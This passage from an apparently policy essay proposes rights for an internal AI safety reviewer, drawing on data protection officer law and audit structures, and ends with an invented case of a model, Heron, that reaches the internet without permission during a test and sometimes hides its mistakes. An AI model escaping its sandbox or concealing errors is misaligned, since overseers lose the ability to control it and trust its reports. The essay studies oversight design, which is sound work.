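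In 2017, WP29, a group of national data protection regulators, adopted guidelines that cover meetings, which the Article does not mention. The group advises organisations to invite the officer regularly to meetings of senior and middle managers, and recommends the officer's presence whenever managers take a decision that affects data protection. Managers should pass on the relevant information early enough for the officer to give proper advice, and should record their reasons if they reject it. An officer who still disagrees should be able to put the dissent to top management and to the people making the decision. WP29 also counts a threat, such as a hint about a blocked promotion, as a penalty.

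A data protection officer cannot block a decision. *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a legal commentary, describes the role as an independent adviser and monitor with no power to give orders to staff or management.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced WP29, coordinated a 2023 survey of how the law worked in practice. Regulators received 17,490 replies, according to the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the median country, only 46% of officers worked full time in the role, and 34% served several organisations. Many officers had no deputy. Respondents most often said that the officer reported to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% said the officer was not expected to report to top management at all, although the law requires it.

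One of the officer's tasks is to monitor data protection impact assessments, which organisations carry out before starting a risky project. This is the task most like reviewing an AI model before release, and officers were least likely to have it. The median share of respondents with this task was 70%, and in one country the share was 31%.

These figures probably make the organisations look better than they are, because the organisations sent in 15,108 of the replies themselves. At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised. Regulators in Ireland, Latvia and Malta found that organisations generally followed their officers' advice. But the survey did not measure whether people's data was any safer as a result.

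The EDPB also warns that officers who help decide how their organisation uses personal data, as 17% did in the median country, may later have to criticise their own decision. An AI safety reviewer has the same problem, so she should attend the meeting and state a view but not help design the plan she is judging.

Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks the rules on data protection officers up to €10 million, or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Poland's regulator has imposed a fine partly because an organisation had not involved its officer, and in 2022 Belgium's regulator issued a decision about an officer's lack of involvement. Such cases are a small part of data protection enforcement. The Dutch regulator had mostly treated the officer's position as an aggravating circumstance in cases about other issues, and had never issued a decision on that subject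 alone.

The law gives officers good rights but states them in general terms, and many organisations have complied by appointing a part-time officer who sees top management twice a year. A rule for AI developers would need to specify dates, deputies and the decisions it covers.

### Who would hold the rights

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapts a structure that most banks already use. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create the risks and remain responsible for managing them. The second line is a risk team that advises and challenges the first. A chief risk officer leads this team and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

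A safety reviewer belongs in the second line, where the main danger is that she unknowingly sees only what the first line chooses to show her. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the structure reduces risk. He also discusses the objection that it creates false reassurance, quoting Davies and Zhivitskaya's remark that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." The bank research on moral licensing raised a similar worry. A partial remedy is to name in the minutes of each decision one executive who answers for the risk, so that nobody can treat the reviewer's presence as a transfer of responsibility.

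The third line could check that the reviewer is told about everything she should be. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework only superficially. They could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. He accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

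In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect audits of release approvals, escalation routes and overrides to cause less friction than audits of the models themselves, because checking these procedures doesn't hold up technical work. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only once for every three releases. A quarterly check of the reviewer's records would be more useful.

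Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want American states to amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in the subject, and would recommend a compliance framework and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen compare it to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, and argue that the danger justifies the cost to startups.

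Fan and Nguyen's proposal would help at a company whose directors know little about AI. But it resembles the Dodd-Frank mandate for bank risk committees, which had no clear effect on risk. The proposal does not give the committee a right to see a particular model's test results or to delay that model's release, and OpenAI's committee already has more power than that. Finding three independent experts for every startup would also be hard in such a small field.

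*AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* contains the strongest proposal for internal use. An oversight board would have the final say on whether a company may use a new model internally, and a written framework would set out what information the board could demand. The board could review internal use daily, audit who has access, and ask for regular updates on models that change often. Its members might come from outside the company or even from a government agency.

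No single body could do all of this well, because outside directors cannot attend several meetings a week and an employee cannot easily overrule a chief executive. The most workable arrangement probably combines a full-time reviewer with her own staff, a committee of independent directors who hear her objections, and internal auditors who check that the company has told her about every decision it should have.

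### Eight clauses

The table sets out a possible rule for such a reviewer. The rule does not include a right of approval, although a company could add one. The time limits are judgements, and no study supports one exact number over another.

| Clause | Main requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Triggers | Listed events start a review; anyone claiming an exemption must send it to the reviewer with reasons | OpenAI's model that nearly skipped review |
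| 2. Notice and papers | 14 days' notice and full papers 7 days ahead, including raw test results; 24 hours for a restart after an incident | The three-minute briefing on Columbia's foam strike |
| 3. Presence | No valid decision unless the reviewer or her deputy attends | The Challenger teleconference |
| 4. Recorded objection | The reviewer states "for" or "against"; whoever overrules her gives written reasons | Rockwell's misunderstood warning about ice |
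| 5. Escalation | An objection suspends the decision until independent directors hear it, within 7 days; listed incidents go to them automatically | Credit Suisse's long-running limit breaches |
| 6. Vacancy | The deputy takes over at once; after 30 days without a permanent reviewer, the company may not start new training runs or releases | Silicon Valley Bank's months without a chief risk officer |
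| 7. Protection | Independent directors approve the reviewer's appointment, pay and removal | The removal of Lehman's chief risk officer from her post |
| 8. Enforcement | A regulator can inspect the records and impose fines | Voluntary promises that a company can rewrite |

**Triggers.** Managers could get around the first clause by settling matters in private messages and using the meeting to confirm them. No rule can prevent this completely, but starting a large training run, giving a model access to new tools and opening it to customers all require somebody to change a computer system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends borrowing the controls that require two people to authorise a sensitive action. If the system that starts training runs required a review number, executives could not start one by informal agreement alone. Auditors could also compare the list of runs with the list of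 reviews and count the runs that had no review.

The same control gives the third clause practical effect. Declaring a release invalid achieves little once a company has published the model's weights, so the check has to happen before the system releases the files.

Giving more people access to the papers increases the risk of leaks. Test results for an unreleased model can reveal security flaws or dangerous abilities, and competitors would pay for them. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving people different levels of access, letting them read the most sensitive material only in a secure room, and ending their access after a set time. The reviewer and her deputy would need to see everything. A summary would usually be enough for directors, provided that the staff who ran the tests wrote it and any director could ask to see the evidence behind it.

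If papers arrive late, the meeting should be delayed by the same number of days. Otherwise, a team in a hurry benefits from sending them the night before.

The attendance rule should cover only decisions to start, continue, expand or release, because the company must be able to pause a run, restrict a model or shut one down without waiting for anybody. If the reviewer and her deputy both miss a meeting after proper notice, an independent director should be able to take her place, so that she can't block a decision by not attending.

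**Objections.** Written reasons can easily become routine, with the reviewer attaching the same reservations to every model and executives pasting in the same reply. The rule could require her to name the danger and say what evidence would change her mind. Executives would then have to answer that point. Lawyers may advise everyone to write as little as possible, since the documents could appear in a lawsuit. Pennsylvania dealt with this in hospitals by keeping safety committees' papers out of court. A similar protection might make AI reviewers' objections franker but also make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

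Suspending a decision because of a reviewer's objection costs money when the objection is mistaken. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer wrongly delays four decisions a year by a week each, and each week costs the company $50 million, for a total of $200 million a year. If the worst plausible accident would do $20 billion of damage, the suspensions break even when they cut the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point, because 1% of $20 billion is $200 million. Much of the damage could fall on people outside the company, so executives who count only the company's losses would undervalue the suspensions.

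If the directors do not meet within seven days, the suspension should continue, so that the people who want the release have a reason to arrange the meeting.

Freezing new runs and releases while the safety reviewer's post is vacant targets the danger more directly than Congressman Casten's proposed cap on bank growth. It also tempts the company to appoint someone weak just to end the freeze, so the independent directors must approve the choice. Some organisations in the data protection survey had no officer because the last one had quit and they could not find another. AI companies may face the same shortage, so having a trained deputy matters more than the freeze.

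**Protection.** A reviewer can lose her independence without anyone threatening to dismiss her. Many AI company employees own shares, so a successful launch makes them richer. Paying the reviewer in cash, for a single fixed term, would reduce that pressure. She might still come to see things as her colleagues do, and for this sort of reason Schuett recommends outside auditors and testers to complement internal audit. The directors must also be able to remove a reviewer who is not up to the job, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors wanted in 2022. They should hear from her first and send their reasons to the regulator. The ban on penalties should cover both the reviewer and the testers who supply her evidence.

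A legislature could put the eight clauses into law, or a regulator with rule-making power, such as New York's new office for AI developers, might adopt some of them. Each quarter the company would report how many triggers occurred, how many meetings the reviewer attended, and how often executives overruled her. Those numbers would reveal few trade secrets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California and New York cannot independently verify the summaries of internal risks they receive, so the regulator would also need to inspect the records in person. Nuclear regulators in the United States already keep inspectors on site.

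### Why scaling decisions are harder to catch

A training run continues unless somebody stops it, so a rule that gives the reviewer a seat "when the company decides to continue" may never apply. One solution is to authorise training for a limited period, such as 60 days or half of the planned computing, whichever came first. The run would then stop unless a meeting renewed the permission. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends expiring permissions for access to internal models, and the same idea works for training. A pause wastes expensive computing time, so managers would have a strong reason to hold the renewal meeting early.

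Internal use is harder still, because there may be no clear moment when it begins. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can gradually go from an experiment to a tool the company relies on. Staff may retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or copy it into several versions that develop separately. It may also have more access and fewer safeguards than the public version. A company might assess the model in January, then change it every day through February, judging each change too small to need another assessment. By March, the model could be substantially more capable than the one the company assessed.

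Current rules leave much of that judgement to the company. Neither California nor New York defines the "extensive" internal use that its law covers. The EU's code of practice ties new assessments to material changes, and Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what is material.

Measuring change from the last reviewed version would close part of this gap. Suppose a review is due when a model's score on a hacking test rises by five points, and each update adds two. Comparing each version only with the one before it would never trigger a review, even after ten updates had added 20 points. Comparing it with the last reviewed version would trigger one at the third update, when the total rise reaches six points, and again at the sixth and ninth, since the count restarts after each review.

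Test scores miss some changes, so the list should also include events that need no judgement:

- the first use of a model by staff outside the team training it
- any new permission to change code, start training runs or direct other models
- any internet access that the company has not authorised
- 60 days since the last review

The list will produce some pointless reviews. Giving a model access to the office calendar, for example, does not justify a two-hour meeting. The reviewer should be able to clear minor items like this in writing, but the team requesting the change must not have that power.

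### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company plans to train a model called Heron in 2027 under these clauses. The events are invented, but several resemble real ones.

| Date in 2027 | Trigger | What the reviewer receives | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Notice of a new training run | Planned size, expected abilities, security plan, test schedule | Questions the researchers and asks for an extra test |
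| 25 January | Meeting to start training | Full papers, since 18 January | Supports the start, which covers half of the planned computing |
| 15 March | Permission runs out | Results for the half-trained model, since 8 March | Supports renewal |
| 6 April | Heron reaches the internet without permission during a test, and the run stops | Automatic alert and the activity logs | Interviews the engineers; the directors also receive the alert |
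| 8 April | Meeting to restart | Incident findings, since 7 April | Objects because no monitor covers the tests, which suspends the restart |
| 13 April | Independent directors hear the objection | The executives' written reasons | Argues her case; the directors allow a restart once monitors are running, on 15 April |
| 17 May | First use by staff outside the training team | Tests for deception and a list of permissions, since 10 May | Supports it, provided Heron cannot change training code |
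| 14 June | Request to let Heron change training code | Comparison with the version reviewed in May, since 7 June | Objects, and the executives withdraw the request |
| 5 July | A partner asks to try Heron on 1,000 customers | The partner's plan | Confirms that this counts as a release, so the trial must wait |
| 2 August | Release meeting | Full papers, since 26 July | Objects because Heron sometimes hides its mistakes |
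| 6 August | Independent directors hear the objection | The executives' written reasons | Loses the argument, and the company releases Heron that day |

The reviewer gets what she asks for in April and June but not in August. She could have stopped the release with an approval right, but these clauses only let her make sure that the directors understand the problem before they accept it and that nobody can later claim she had been satisfied.

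Her two suspensions, seven days in April and four in August, took up about 6% of the 193 days between the start of training and release. The notice periods would add further delay if a team was ready to proceed and had to wait, but most of them would overlap with work the company had to do anyway, such as finishing tests. Some delays could be much longer. Schuett thinks internal auditors examining OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 might have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He argues that such a delay could also be in a developer's own interest, since a rushed release can damage its finances and reputation.

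The April alert is the most valuable entry in the table and depends least on the reviewer's skill. OpenAI's staff saw a similar warning sign before the Hugging Face attack but didn't grasp how serious it was. Heron's engineers don't have to decide whether the event is serious, because under the rule the run stops and the logs go out either way. The weak point is detection, because if the company's systems had failed to detect the connection, no alert would have gone out and the reviewer would have heard nothing until the next scheduled meeting.

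A reviewer with rights over release decisions alone would have become involved on 5 July if somebody recognised the partner's trial as a release, and otherwise on 19 July, when the notice for the August meeting was due. By 5 July, Heron would have been in use around the company for seven weeks, perhaps with permission to change training code, and three months would have passed since it escaped onto the internet.
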